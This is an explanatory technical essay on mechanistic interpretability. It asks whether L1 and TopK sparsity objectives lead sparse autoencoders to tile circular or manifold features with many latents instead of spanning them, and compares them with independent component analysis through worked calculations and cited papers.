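# Do sparsity penalties make sparse autoencoders tile continuous features instead of spanning them?

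## What does it mean to span a continuous feature, and what does it mean to tile it?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a larger one. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who study how trained networks compute their outputs, use SAEs to rewrite that activity as a sum of a few recurring parts that they can inspect one at a time. Each part has a single direction, but some properties inside networks vary continuously and occupy a plane or a larger space, as a compass heading does. An SAE can span such a property with a few directions that together cover the whole space, or tile it with many directions that each respond to one stretch of it.

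### Features that need more than one direction

A language model processes text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and at every layer it holds a list of numbers for each token. That list is the activation vector. In Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, it has 4,096 entries. Single entries seldom have a clear meaning. In a small model that Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, examined, one entry responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. They therefore wrote the activation vector x as a fixed offset plus a weighted sum of directions:

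x ≈ c + f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + …

Each vᵢ is a vector of length one, and the number fᵢ is how strongly that direction is present. According to the one-dimensional form of the linear representation hypothesis, every feature (every meaningful property) has one such direction. A network can store more features than its vectors have dimensions, as long as only a few features are present at once. A set with more directions than dimensions is called overcomplete.

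The days of the week are the standard counterexample. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found that the vectors for the seven days lie in calendar order around a circle in the language models GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. A circle does not split into two one-dimensional features, because its two coordinates depend on each other. When the first is at its maximum, the second must be zero. Engels and colleagues call a feature irreducible if no rotation and shift can separate it into parts that are statistically independent, or into parts that never occur together. They also tested whether models use the circle to answer prompts such as "Two days from Monday is", of which Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B answered 31 and 29 out of 49 correctly. When they moved the point on the circle in an early layer and set the rest of the vector to its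 average, the answer shifted almost as much as when they replaced the entire vector.

The weekday circle may not be continuous. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) looked for anything filling the arcs between the days and found very little. Adding a time of day to a prompt moved the vector by at most 6.3 degrees around the circle, while neighbouring days lie 44 to 60 degrees apart, and phrases about the weather moved it about as far. Prompts expressing uncertainty between two days pulled the vector towards the centre rather than along the arc. The paper does not call the circular arrangement spurious, and it leaves continuous properties such as colour for later work. Seven latents, one for each day, might still be a fair description of seven separate states, so a clean test needs a circle on which every angle occurs.

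Other candidates are easier to accept as continuous. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, found curved arrangements in Llama-3.1-8B for colour, temperature, age and calendar year, among others. They model an activation vector as a sum

x = m₁ + m₂ + … ,

in which each term is a point on a curve or surface of its own, and only a few of the many possible terms are present for any one input. If every curve is a straight ray from the origin, the model reduces to the linear representation hypothesis. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, use the same additive picture and assume in addition that the spaces of different features are at right angles, which simplifies the mathematics but does not hold exactly in practice. Bhalla and colleagues do not claim that real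 networks obey the model. They adopt it because it allows exact definitions.

The feature subspace is the smallest linear space that contains the feature, and d is its dimension. This can be larger than the feature's number of degrees of freedom. A circle around the origin has one degree of freedom, the angle, but the smallest linear space that contains it is a plane, so d = 2. For a sphere, d = 3.

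### The sparse autoencoder

An SAE has an encoder, which computes one number for each of its units, and a decoder, which turns those numbers back into an activation vector. The units are called latents. In the version that Bricken and colleagues trained, the encoder is

f = ReLU(W(x − c) + b),

where W is a matrix of weights, b is a list of offsets, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. The decoder is

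x̂ = Df + c.

The columns of the matrix D are the directions v₁, v₂ and so on, one for each latent, and all have length one. Training adjusts W, D, b and c to minimise the average over the data of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|f₁| + |f₂| + …).

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is the L1 penalty. Because ReLU removes negative values, the penalty is the sum of the activations multiplied by the constant λ. The directions have a fixed length because training could otherwise halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction, by halving every activation and doubling the length of every direction.

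In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) dropped the L1 term, partly because it shrinks all activations towards zero. Their encoder is f = TopK(W(x − c)), which keeps the k largest values for each input and sets the rest to zero, and the training loss is only the reconstruction error. Their code also applies a ReLU, though the k largest values were almost always positive without it. In both designs, a latent can only add its direction to the sum, never subtract it.

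Both designs also produce a flat dictionary, in which nothing in the formulas marks two latents as belonging to the same feature. Dictionaries can be very large. Bricken and colleagues used up to 131,072 latents for vectors with 512 entries, and Gao and colleagues trained a dictionary with 16 million latents on GPT-4. Training could therefore produce many latents for a single circle.

### Two ways to rebuild a circle

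Take a feature whose values lie on a circle of radius r in a plane, at the points (r cos θ, r sin θ), with every angle θ equally likely. The feature contributes zero when it is absent. Michaud and colleagues trained SAEs with 4, 8 and 24 latents on such a circle and recorded the arc on which each latent was active. The hand calculations that follow do not come from any of the papers.

Four latents can rebuild the circle exactly if their directions point right, left, up and down, the encoder uses the same four directions, and all offsets are zero. The activations are then ReLU(r cos θ), ReLU(−r cos θ), ReLU(r sin θ) and ReLU(−r sin θ). For any number a, ReLU(a) − ReLU(−a) = a, so the right and left latents together give the horizontal coordinate, and the up and down latents give the vertical one. At 150 degrees, the left latent is 0.87r, the up latent is 0.5r, and the other two are zero.

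Two directions are enough to span a plane in linear algebra, but ReLU latents can't take negative values, so two latents at right angles reach only the quarter of the plane between them. Four is the smallest number that can reconstruct the circle exactly, provided that the latents stay at zero when the feature is absent. Under that condition, each latent can be active on at most half of the circle. At least two latents must be active at almost every point, since one alone produces only points on its own line, and it takes at least four half-circles to cover a circle twice. Two latents are enough if the offset c moves to (−r, −r), because then neither coordinate of x − c is ever negative. But those two latents would be active on almost every input, including all the inputs that lack the feature, and so would incur a large sparsity penalty.

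With 24 latents whose directions point outwards at intervals of 15 degrees, every point on the circle either lies on one of these directions or is a positive mixture of the two nearest. A point midway between two neighbours, for example, is the sum of 0.504r times each. A one-layer encoder cannot produce exactly these weights, because each activation along the circle is a cosine minus a threshold, cut off at zero. But if the threshold lets each latent respond to an arc of 37 degrees, two or three latents are active at any point, and the reconstruction error is at most about 5 per cent of r.

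Fixing the radius makes the 24 latents look better than they otherwise would. The four-latent solution works at any radius, but the thresholds of the 24 latents are suited to only one, and a point at nine tenths of that radius would activate none of them. Real features do vary in strength. Engels and colleagues found that the weekday, month and year circles in GPT-2 had an additional "intensity" direction, which appeared as a changing radius and made the whole shape closer to a cone.

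### Capture, shattering and dilution

Bhalla and colleagues turned the contrast into definitions. An SAE captures a feature at precision ε if there is one fixed set S of at most d latents such that, for every point x of the feature,

‖x − (sum of fᵢvᵢ over the latents i in S)‖ ≤ ε.

A sparse autoencoder spans a continuous feature when it represents every value of the feature with the same small set of latents. These latents act as coordinate axes, like east and north on a map, and no single latent corresponds to a particular value.

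By this count a circle needs two latents, so on a strict reading the four latents along the axes would fail the definition. This happens because Bhalla and colleagues count directions as in linear algebra, and their supporting theorem replaces the trained encoder with an idealised procedure that can use negative weights. We can reasonably count an opposite pair of ReLU latents as one axis, in which case capture takes 2d latents instead of d.

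The theorem states that low reconstruction error leads to capture if the dictionary contains d directions that span the subspace and if no two directions in the dictionary are too similar. For a circle, the cosine of the angle between any two directions must stay below one third in absolute value. Neighbours among the 24 directions have a cosine of 0.97, so they do not meet this condition. The theorem therefore applies only when the directions are not crowded, and it is still uncertain whether training crowds them.

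The alternative to spanning is tiling, in which many latents are each active on only one region of the feature and their joint activity gives the position. Bhalla and colleagues take the idea from neuroscience. Place cells in the hippocampus each fire in one part of a room, so an animal's position can be worked out from which cells are firing. They distinguish two forms of tiling.

In shattering, the sets of latents active in different regions barely overlap. Suppose only the strongest of the 24 latents can be active, as in a TopK autoencoder with k = 1. Each latent then covers a 15-degree arc, and the active latent changes as a point moves round the circle from one arc to the next. The reconstruction uses the nearest latent's direction, with an error of at most 0.13r. The number of latents needed depends on the length of the curve and the accuracy required, not on d.

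In dilution, the active sets overlap heavily, yet no small set of latents accounts for the feature. The same 24 directions show this if all thresholds are zero and each latent has an encoder weight of one sixth along its own direction. Every latent is then active on half of the circle, twelve are active at any point, and their sum rebuilds the point exactly. Two points 15 degrees apart share eleven of their twelve latents, while opposite points share none. The four latents along the axes return only one sixth of the vector on their own. *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, a companion article from Goodfire, the company where much of this research took place, gives an example from a real model. One latent responds to cold weather and another to extreme heat, and each covers its own end of the temperature curve. Bhalla and colleagues place the SAEs they trained on Llama-3.1-8B in this mixed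 state.

All of these solutions reconstruct the circle well or perfectly, so you can't tell from a low reconstruction error which one an SAE has found. The solutions do look different when you inspect their latents. A latent from a shattered circle looks like a detector for one value, and nothing about it indicates that its neighbours are part of the same circle.

The first question is which solution training favours. Engels and colleagues argued early on that a sparsity penalty discourages two latents that must both be active all the time, so a dictionary will probably learn many directions in the plane instead. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) similarly concludes that the standard objective favours extra directions inside the subspace over a basis alone. Neither argument by itself shows how large this effect is, or whether it comes from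 the penalty, the supply of spare latents or the form of the encoder.

The second question is whether merging latents after training removes the difference between tiling and spanning. All 24 directions lie in the plane of the circle, so pooling them recovers the plane, just as pooling the four does. If merging worked as easily on real networks, the main drawback of tiling would be the extra latents it uses. But pooling the directions on the circle requires already knowing which latents belong together, and a flat dictionary does not contain that information.

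## Why does independent component analysis find the plane of a circle but no preferred axes in it?

If a sparsity penalty were enough to make a dictionary tile, independent component analysis (ICA), an older method that also looks for sparse coordinates, should tile too. ICA describes n-dimensional data with at most n directions, chosen so that the coordinates along them are as independent as possible. Signal-processing researchers developed it for problems such as separating two voices recorded by two microphones. *ICA Lens* (Liu and Han, 2026) applies it to the activation vectors of three language models, GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B Base. On a circle, ICA can find the plane, but nothing in the data favours one pair of axes in that plane over another.

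### How ICA chooses its directions

The model, as Hyvärinen and Oja (2000), in *Independent component analysis*, set it out, is

x = As = s₁a₁ + s₂a₂ + … + sₙaₙ,

where x is the observed vector, the sᵢ are hidden coordinates that vary independently of one another, and the aᵢ are the columns of an unknown n × n matrix A. The sum resembles the output of an SAE decoder, but it has exactly as many terms as there are dimensions, and the coordinates can be negative. ICA estimates A from many samples of x. It cannot determine the length or sign of a column, because doubling aᵢ and halving sᵢ leaves x unchanged, so by convention every coordinate has variance one.

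The usual procedure is to first subtract the mean and then whiten the data. Whitening is a linear transformation that gives every coordinate variance one and removes all correlation between coordinates. After whitening, only a rotation (possibly with a reflection) remains to be found, which has n(n − 1)/2 free parameters where A had n². In two dimensions, this leaves one angle instead of four numbers.

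Correlations cannot determine the angle of the axes, because whitened data stay white under any rotation. Hyvärinen and Oja give the example of four equally likely points, (0, 1), (0, −1), (1, 0) and (−1, 0). The two coordinates are uncorrelated but not independent, since whenever one is non-zero the other must be zero. If we rotate the axes by 45 degrees, the points become (±0.71, ±0.71) in all four combinations, and the coordinates are independent.

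ICA finds the angle with the help of the central limit theorem, according to which a sum of independent variables tends to be closer to a Gaussian bell curve than the variables themselves. An axis that mixes several hidden coordinates therefore gives a more Gaussian projection than an axis that isolates one. ICA rotates the axes until the projections are as far from Gaussian as possible, and the function that measures this distance is the contrast. A classical choice is the excess kurtosis, which for a coordinate y with mean zero and variance one is

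E[y⁴] − 3,

where E stands for the average over the data. It is zero for a Gaussian, negative for a flat distribution, and positive for a coordinate that is usually near zero and occasionally large. A few extreme samples can distort the fourth power, so many algorithms, including the one that Liu and Han use, replace y⁴ with log cosh y, which grows only in proportion to |y| when y is large.

ICA and sparse autoencoders are related because a sparse coordinate, one that is usually near zero and occasionally large, is non-Gaussian. *σ-PCA* (2023) describes maximising sparsity as one way of maximising non-Gaussianity. Even the L1 penalty can serve as an ICA contrast function, because with the variance held at one, a smaller average of |y| means a sparser coordinate. Liu and Han found some evidence of this connection in trained SAEs, whose decoder directions were substantially more non-Gaussian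 than random directions although the training objective has no explicit non-Gaussianity term.

### The contrast on a circle

The points are again (r cos θ, r sin θ), with every angle equally likely. The calculations on the circle here and below are worked by hand. Both coordinates have mean zero and variance r²/2, and their product averages to zero, so they are uncorrelated. Whitening therefore only rescales the circle to radius √2. The whitened coordinates are still dependent, because their squares always add up to 2.

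Along an axis at angle φ, the whitened coordinate is √2 cos(θ − φ). If θ is uniform, so is θ − φ, and the coordinate has the same distribution for every φ. Any contrast computed from that distribution is therefore flat. The excess kurtosis is −1.5 along every axis. At radius one, before whitening, the average of |cos θ| is 2/π and so is the average of |sin θ|, which gives a total L1 cost of

4/π ≈ 1.27

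for every pair of perpendicular axes. At a single point, rotation does make a difference: the sum |cos θ| + |sin θ| is 1 if an axis passes through the point and 1.41 if the point lies midway between two axes. But one pair of axes has to serve the whole circle, and whatever a rotation saves at some angles it adds at others.

The same holds when the feature varies in strength. The relevant class in Szabó, Póczos and Lőrincz's *Separation Theorem for Independent Subspace Analysis with Sufficient Conditions* is the spherically symmetric distributions, which no rotation changes. A random radius multiplied by a uniformly random direction belongs to this class if the two are independent, so its projections onto all lines through the centre have the same distribution. Two independent Gaussian coordinates of equal variance also belong to it, which is why Hyvärinen and Oja exclude Gaussian sources.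 Every choice of axes gives independent coordinates for the Gaussian pair, but no choice does for the circle.

An ICA program still returns two axes in the plane. Their directions depend on the random starting position and on chance variation in the sample, so a second run may return the same plane with different axes. Unevenly distributed angles can create a real preference, as the four-point example shows. Seven evenly spaced points create almost no preference, because their kurtosis is the same along every axis and their average L1 penalty varies by less than 1 per cent as the axes turn. A lack of preferred axes is therefore not evidence that a circle, such as the one formed by the weekdays, is continuous.

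### A circle that is usually absent

Most features are absent from most inputs. Suppose that the circle is present with probability p and contributes zero otherwise. At radius one, each coordinate then has variance p/2 and an average fourth power of 3p/8, so its excess kurtosis is

(3p/8) / (p/2)² − 3 = 1.5/p − 3.

| Probability p that the feature is present | Excess kurtosis of each coordinate | Average of \|y\| at variance one |
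|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.5 | 0.90 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.64 |
| 0.1 | 12 | 0.28 |
| 0.01 | 147 | 0.09 |

Below p = 0.5, the kurtosis is positive, and a rare circle is extremely sparse by ICA's measure. The contrast is still the same for every axis in the plane, because the projection onto each axis is zero when the feature is absent.

ICA can find the plane because kurtosis changes when an axis tilts out of it. For example, a third direction, perpendicular to the plane, might carry an unrelated feature that also has an excess kurtosis of 147. Hyvärinen and Oja show that the kurtosis of a weighted sum of independent variables is the sum of their kurtoses, each multiplied by the fourth power of its weight. An axis halfway between the plane and the third direction has both weights at 0.71, so its kurtosis is 147/4 + 147/4 = 73.5, half that of either feature alone. An axis halfway between two perpendicular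 directions inside the plane keeps the full 147, since the addition rule does not apply to dependent coordinates. Across three perpendicular axes, the total kurtosis reaches its maximum of 441 only if two axes lie in the plane and the third points along the unrelated feature.

### Grouping the components afterwards

ICA assumes that every independent part of the data is one-dimensional, and a circle violates this. Cardoso (1998), in *Multidimensional independent component analysis*, proposed dropping the assumption. He observed that ICA's answer is unique when stated as a set of lines, since a line has no length or sign to determine, and he then allowed planes and larger subspaces in place of lines. He illustrated this with a recording of heart signals from a pregnant woman, in which the mother's heartbeat takes up two dimensions and the foetus's one. Researchers now usually call the method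 independent subspace analysis.

*Towards a general independent subspace analysis* (Theis) shows that if the data have finite variance and contain no Gaussian part, the irreducible independent subspaces are unique up to their order, but the basis inside each one is arbitrary. The data therefore determine the circle's plane but not the axes within it. Hyvärinen and Hoyer's (2000) model of natural images also has no preferred axes within a subspace. As Szabó and colleagues describe it, the model assumes that the lengths of the projections onto different subspaces are independent, and it is restricted to spherically symmetric distributions. For the circle, the length of the projection onto its plane is r when the feature is present and zero when it is absent, whatever the angle.

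Independent subspace analysis does not always need an algorithm of its own. Szabó and colleagues credit Cardoso with first noting that one can run ordinary ICA and then sort the components into groups that depend on one another. Correlations cannot guide the sorting, because whitening has removed them, but the squares of the coordinates can. For two independent coordinates with variance one, the product of the squares averages to 1. For two coordinates of a circle that is present with probability p, it averages to 1/(2p), or 50 when p is 0.01. (At p = 0.5 the average happens to be exactly 1, and the test has to use some other statistic.)

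*Independent Process Analysis without A Priori Dimensional Information* explains why this shortcut often works. The dependence between groups equals the total dependence among the coordinates minus the dependence within the groups. ICA makes the total small, and sorting the coordinates into groups then puts as much of the remaining dependence as possible inside the groups.

The proof covers only certain distributions. Szabó and colleagues showed that the shortcut gives the right subspaces if the entropies of the hidden coordinates satisfy an inequality. Spherically symmetric features satisfy it, and so do two-dimensional features whose distribution stays the same after a quarter turn. The general principle was still a conjecture in Szabó, Póczos and Lőrincz's 2012 review, *Separation theorem for independent subspace analysis and its consequences*.

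In simulations, Theis mixed a two-dimensional source with a one-dimensional one and ran three ICA algorithms on the mixture 100 times. JADE and Extended Infomax found the correct subspaces up to the order of the components, but FastICA, which Liu and Han adapted for language models, did not. The sorting step can also fail. In a ten-dimensional test with five sources, Theis's own method mistook a two-dimensional source for two one-dimensional ones, and the result was sensitive to the threshold below which he treated a dependence as zero.

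When the sorting is right, it costs nothing. ICA with all n components is an invertible change of basis, and grouping only puts brackets around some terms of the sum. The part of x that belongs to the circle is

m₁ = s₁a₁ + s₂a₂,

and if the two axes turn, the coordinates turn with them and leave m₁ the same. At 150 degrees on a circle of radius one, horizontal and vertical axes give the coordinates −0.87 and 0.5. Axes turned by 30 degrees give −0.5 and 0.87. Both pairs add up to the same point, and from either we can calculate the angle and the radius. Two components are enough here, where an SAE needs four latents, because ICA coordinates can be negative.

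Two qualifications apply to language models. First, Liu and Han use fewer components when a layer is difficult to fit, and they divide every activation vector by its length beforehand, so their version does not fully preserve the original vector. Second, if the network stores more features than dimensions, no square matrix A can give every feature its own directions. Grouping a complete basis still loses no information, but the groups may no longer match the features. Theis warns that when data do not fit the ICA model, the result can depend on the contrast and the algorithm.

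### Why ICA cannot tile the circle

After whitening, the ICA directions are orthogonal, so at most two of them can lie in the same plane. Undoing the whitening can change the angles between them, but a third still cannot lie in that plane, because n directions must be linearly independent to span n dimensions. A sparsity objective is therefore not enough to produce tiling, since however strongly the contrast favours sparse coordinates, ICA has no extra directions to cover other parts of the circle.

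In *ICA with Reconstruction Cost for Efficient Overcomplete Feature Learning*, Le, Karpenko and colleagues replaced ICA's requirement that directions be perpendicular with a penalty on reconstruction error, which allows more directions than dimensions. They also derived a formal connection between this method and sparse autoencoders. An SAE has more directions than dimensions too, and it also forbids negative activations.

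Liu and Han compared activation patterns and found that ICA components were often strongly active across a whole set of tokens related to one concept, while SAE latents more often responded to isolated tokens. We would expect this if SAEs divide up features that ICA leaves whole, but it is weak evidence for tiling, because a latent that detects a rare one-dimensional feature would also respond to only a few tokens.

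## Why does an L1 penalty reward extra directions in a plane that is already spanned?

Independent component analysis has only two axes for the plane of a circle, and a point's coordinates on them have an average L1 norm of 1.27 times the radius. A sparse autoencoder usually has spare latents. If some of them point in other directions within the plane, the autoencoder can reconstruct each point from the directions nearest to it. The activations then add up to less, which lowers the L1 penalty even though the two axes already reconstructed every point perfectly.

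### The cost of exact reconstruction

A code is the list of activations for one input, and an optimal code is the one with the lowest loss. A trained encoder may not find it, but optimal codes show what the penalty favours when nothing else interferes. The loss figures that follow are hand calculations, not results from a paper.

Suppose that n directions of length one point outwards from the centre of the circle at equal angles, and that activations can be zero or positive but not negative. The directions divide the circle into n sectors. Take a point at distance r from the centre, at an angle φ from the line through the middle of its sector. The two directions that border the sector each make an angle of π/n with that line. If their activations are a and b, measuring distance along the line gives

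(a + b) cos(π/n) = r cos φ,

so the L1 cost is

a + b = r cos φ / cos(π/n).

No other exact code is cheaper, because every other direction makes a larger angle with the middle line and so covers less distance along it per unit of activation. The cost is r when the point lies on one of the directions and highest when it lies midway between two. Averaged over the sector, it is

r (n/π) tan(π/n).

| Number of directions | Highest cost | Average cost | Average compared with four directions |
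|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.000r | 1.654r | 30% higher |
| 4 | 1.414r | 1.273r | – |
| 8 | 1.082r | 1.055r | 17% lower |
| 24 | 1.009r | 1.006r | 21% lower |
| Limit as n grows | r | r | 21% lower |

(Three directions are enough here because the activations can take any non-negative values. A one-layer ReLU encoder that stays at zero when the feature is absent needs four.)

The L1 penalty can never fall below r, since one unit of activation moves the reconstruction by at most one unit of length. Adding directions can therefore reduce the penalty by at most about 21 per cent relative to four latents along the half-axes, and eight directions already achieve four fifths of that reduction. Each further doubling of n removes roughly three quarters of the remaining excess over r.

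Extra latents lower the L1 penalty only if they point in new directions. Two latents with the same direction can split an activation of 1 into 0.5 and 0.5, but these still sum to 1, so the penalty doesn't change. For a given number of directions, even spacing gives the lowest penalty, because widening one gap between neighboring directions adds more to the penalty than narrowing another removes.

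The average L1 penalty for a basis grows with the dimension. On a sphere in three dimensions, latents along the six half-axes give an average penalty of 1.5r. The average is 1.70r in four dimensions and 2.33r in eight. The lower limit is still r, so extra directions can reduce the penalty by up to 21 per cent for a circle, 33 per cent for a sphere in three dimensions and 57 per cent in eight dimensions. Approaching the limit also takes far more directions in higher dimensions, because the number needed to come within a given angle of every point grows exponentially with the dimension.

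The excess over r arises because the L1 penalty sums the absolute values of the coordinates. If the penalty on two perpendicular latents were √(f₁² + f₂²) instead of |f₁| + |f₂|, it would equal r at every angle, and adding more directions would not reduce it.

### How shrinkage bends the angle

Exact reconstruction is not the cheapest option under an L1 penalty. Lowering an activation slightly saves a fixed amount of penalty for each unit and at first adds almost no error, so an optimal code always falls a little short. Dalili and Mahdavi, in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, write the loss with half the squared error,

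½‖x − Df‖² + λ(|f₁| + |f₂| + …),

which makes the shortfall exactly λ. If a latent points straight at an input of length r, its optimal activation is r − λ. Michaud and colleagues do not halve the squared error, so the λ of 0.1 in their experiments on spheres has the effect of 0.05 here.

With perpendicular axes, each coordinate shrinks by λ separately, and a coordinate smaller than λ becomes zero. This changes the point's angle as well as its length. For example, when λ = 0.1, the point (0.9, 0.436), at distance 1 and an angle of 25.8 degrees, has an optimal reconstruction from horizontal and vertical axes of (0.8, 0.336), at an angle of 22.8 degrees. Both coordinates lose the same amount, but this is a larger share of the smaller one, so the point moves towards the nearer axis.

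The distortion is worst near the axes. Every point within 5.7 degrees of an axis is reconstructed exactly on it, and these points make up about 13 per cent of the circle. If the dictionary contains a direction pointing at (0.9, 0.436), the reconstruction of that point stays at 25.8 degrees and only its distance from the centre shrinks, from 1 to 0.9. With 24 evenly spaced directions, the angle is never wrong by more than 0.8 degrees.

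A fine tiling therefore lowers both parts of the loss. On a circle of radius 1 with λ = 0.1, optimal codes give an average loss of 0.5 with no latents, 0.118 with four, 0.100 with eight and 0.095 with 24. Most of the reduction comes from spanning the plane, which takes only the first four latents. The next twenty lower the loss by only 0.022. Michaud and colleagues likewise found that tiling a circle reduced the total loss "slightly" in trained autoencoders.

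The incentive is also roughly proportional to λ. Without a penalty, four latents reconstruct the circle perfectly and a fifth has nothing to improve.

### When does a new direction become active?

Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley conjectured in 2025 that sparsity penalties encourage autoencoders to cover a curved feature with nearly parallel directions. Dalili and Mahdavi proved a precise statement of this kind for the L1 penalty. They consider a single feature whose points are uniformly distributed on a sphere of radius r in d dimensions. They define a dictionary's risk as its average loss when every point has its optimal code. Their version allows negative activations, so d perpendicular directions can represent what would take 2d ReLU latents.

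The proof starts from the residual, the part of the input that the reconstruction misses. Suppose the dictionary is a basis of d perpendicular directions and all of a point's coordinates are larger than λ in absolute value. Shrinkage then leaves a residual of λ or −λ in each coordinate. The residual has length λ√d, or about 1.41λ for a circle, whereas a single latent pointing at the input would leave a residual of length λ.

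Now add a new direction v to the basis. If its activation rises from zero by a small amount, the error term falls by that amount times v · residual, and the penalty rises by that amount times λ. The new latent therefore stays at zero only if

|v · residual| ≤ λ.

Let S be the sum of the absolute values of v's coordinates in the basis. At points whose coordinates have the same signs as v's, v · residual equals λS. Because v has length one, S is greater than 1 unless v lies along an axis. Every direction in the subspace that does not lie along an axis is therefore worth activating for some points.

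To bound the improvement, Dalili and Mahdavi leave the old activations as they are and give the new latent the activation λ(S − 1). The loss at such a point then falls by ½λ²(S − 1)². If P is the probability that a random point has matching signs and that all its coordinates exceed λ, the average over the whole feature satisfies

fall in risk ≥ ½λ²(S − 1)²P.

For a circle and the diagonal direction, both coordinates of v are 0.71, so S = 1.41 and the loss falls by at least 0.086λ² at each matching point. When λ is small compared with r, P is close to one quarter, so the loss falls by at least 0.021λ² on average.

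This number is very small and greatly understates the real reduction in loss. The theorem establishes that the loss falls, but the size of the drop has to be calculated from the optimal codes. For the point on the diagonal at distance 1, with λ = 0.1, the basis code has two activations of 0.607 and a loss of 0.131. Adding the new latent while leaving those activations unchanged, as in the proof, lowers the loss by less than 0.001. Replacing them with the new latent, at an activation of 0.9, lowers the loss to 0.095, an improvement about 40 times as large. Averaged over the circle, one extra ReLU latent on the diagonal lowers the loss by 0.0045 with optimal codes, while the theorem guarantees only 0.0002.

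The guaranteed improvement from adding a single direction does not keep growing with dimension. For the direction with equal coordinates and small λ, it is 0.033λ² in three dimensions but only 0.007λ² in eight. Each point whose signs match the direction improves more in eight dimensions, but only one point in 256 matches. The total possible improvement grows with d, but achieving it takes more and more latents.

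#### Spare copies of a basis

Dalili and Mahdavi also consider a dictionary that has a full basis and uses its spare latents as copies of basis directions. They show that if λ is less than r/√d, turning one copy towards the diagonal lowers the risk, however small the turn. Such a dictionary is therefore not a local minimum of the risk, even though its basis already spans the feature and the copies do no harm.

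On the circle, turning one of two identical half-axis latents by 5 degrees lowers the average L1 penalty for exact reconstruction by 1 per cent. The penalty falls for points in the sector the latent turns into, because they now have a direction closer to them. It stays the same for points on the other side of the half-axis, because the other latent is still in place.

This result rules out one possible endpoint of training but does not identify the actual one. The theorem does not prove the stronger claim, made in one version of the paper, that directions accumulate until a single latent represents each point, with the number of latents growing exponentially in d. That claim also fails for optimal codes on a circle. With λ = 0.1 and r = 1, about nine in ten points activate two neighbouring latents, and this proportion hardly changes as the directions become more closely spaced.

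The incentive to add directions never stops completely. With n directions, the residual in the middle of a sector has length λ/cos(π/n), which is always greater than λ, so a new direction there would become active. However, the gain soon becomes negligible. Going from 24 directions to infinitely many lowers the loss by about half a per cent.

### Two neighbours for every source

Signal-processing researchers had already studied L1 penalties with closely spaced directions. They try to find a few spikes at unknown positions in a blurred and noisy recording. Position is continuous, and the blurred shape of a spike traces a curve as the spike moves. They usually choose a grid of possible positions, store the blurred shape for each one as a dictionary entry, and minimise half the squared error plus an L1 penalty. This is the same calculation as finding an optimal code for a tiled feature, except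 that the dictionary is fixed in advance.

Duval and Peyré (2015) showed in *Sparse Spikes Deconvolution on Thin Grids* that, under a condition they state, this method returns two spikes of the same sign for each true spike when the grid is fine and the noise is low. One is at the correct position and the other is at an adjacent grid point. This happens even when the true spike lies exactly on the grid. Refining the grid does not remove the second spike, which always appears on the same side. With no noise and λ tending to zero, the L1 problem exactly recovers well-separated spikes if their positions can take any value instead of only grid values.

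For a circle on its own, the optimal code for a point exactly on a decoder direction uses only that latent, while most points between directions use two. But in both problems the L1 penalty depends on the total size of the activations, not their number, so two activations of 0.45 are penalised as much as one of 0.9. Even the most closely spaced dictionary therefore need not divide a feature into regions with one latent each, and neighbouring regions can share latents.

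Ekanadham, Tranchina and Simoncelli proposed a remedy, continuous basis pursuit, which gives each grid point a second coefficient. The first coefficient, a, multiplies the blurred shape at that point. The second, b, multiplies the rate at which the shape changes with position, and the ratio b/a gives how far the spike lies from the grid point. The method limits the size of b to half the grid spacing times a, so that a spike cannot move past the halfway mark to the next grid point. Only a enters the L1 penalty, so moving along the curve within these limits does not increase the penalty.

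Duval and Peyré show that even continuous basis pursuit returns pairs of spikes at low noise, with one inside its own cell and the other at the boundary between two cells. Their result covers λ up to the order of the cube of the grid spacing, a much narrower range than for the ordinary L1 method, where λ can be of the order of the spacing itself.

Ekanadham, Tranchina and Simoncelli also proposed a version that replaces the straight-line approximation with an arc. *Spectral Compressive Sensing with Polar Interpolation* (2013) explains that shifted copies of a waveform all lie on a sphere, so a short stretch of the curve they trace is close to an arc of a circle. Duval and Peyré report that this version seems to work better in practice, though their theorems do not cover it. If a feature is itself a circle, a single arc could in principle cover all of it without a grid.

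### What optimal codes leave out

Dalili and Mahdavi's risk is a lower bound on the training loss of any autoencoder with the same dictionary, because no encoder can do better than the optimal code. A new direction lowers this bound, but the actual loss falls only if the encoder can use that direction. At the point on the diagonal, the optimal code turns off both axis latents once a diagonal latent is available. A ReLU encoder computes each latent separately from the input, so activating the diagonal latent does not turn off the axis latents. Their weights and thresholds would have to change, which would also affect their activations at other points.

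With optimal codes, the L1 penalty for exact reconstruction is proportional to the radius r, so extra directions reduce it by the same percentage at every radius, even when the radius varies from input to input. But when Michaud and colleagues trained autoencoders on data whose distance from the centre varied between 0.5 and 2, the loss stopped falling at about 2d latents, which they interpret as one latent for each half-axis. More directions would still have lowered the L1 penalty in those experiments, so something else must have prevented the autoencoders from using them.

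Dalili and Mahdavi also assume that all angles are equally likely. If a feature takes only seven values on a circle, as the weekdays may, seven latents that each point at one value reach the lower limit of r exactly, so an eighth cannot lower the penalty further. Their risk calculation also covers only one feature. In a real network, a spare latent could instead represent a feature that the dictionary has missed, which may reduce the loss by much more than adding another direction on a circle that the autoencoder already reconstructs well.

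The calculations also depend on a penalty that grows with the size of the activations. TopK has no such penalty, so a basis that reconstructs the circle perfectly with at most k active latents already has a loss of zero.

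## Do TopK and other limits on the number of active latents create the same pressure?

The L1 penalty for a point midway between two perpendicular latents is 41 per cent higher than it would be with a latent pointing straight at the point. With TopK and k = 2, the loss is zero either way. Under TopK, an extra direction can therefore reduce the loss only if the feature gets fewer active latents than are needed to reconstruct it.

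### One active latent or two

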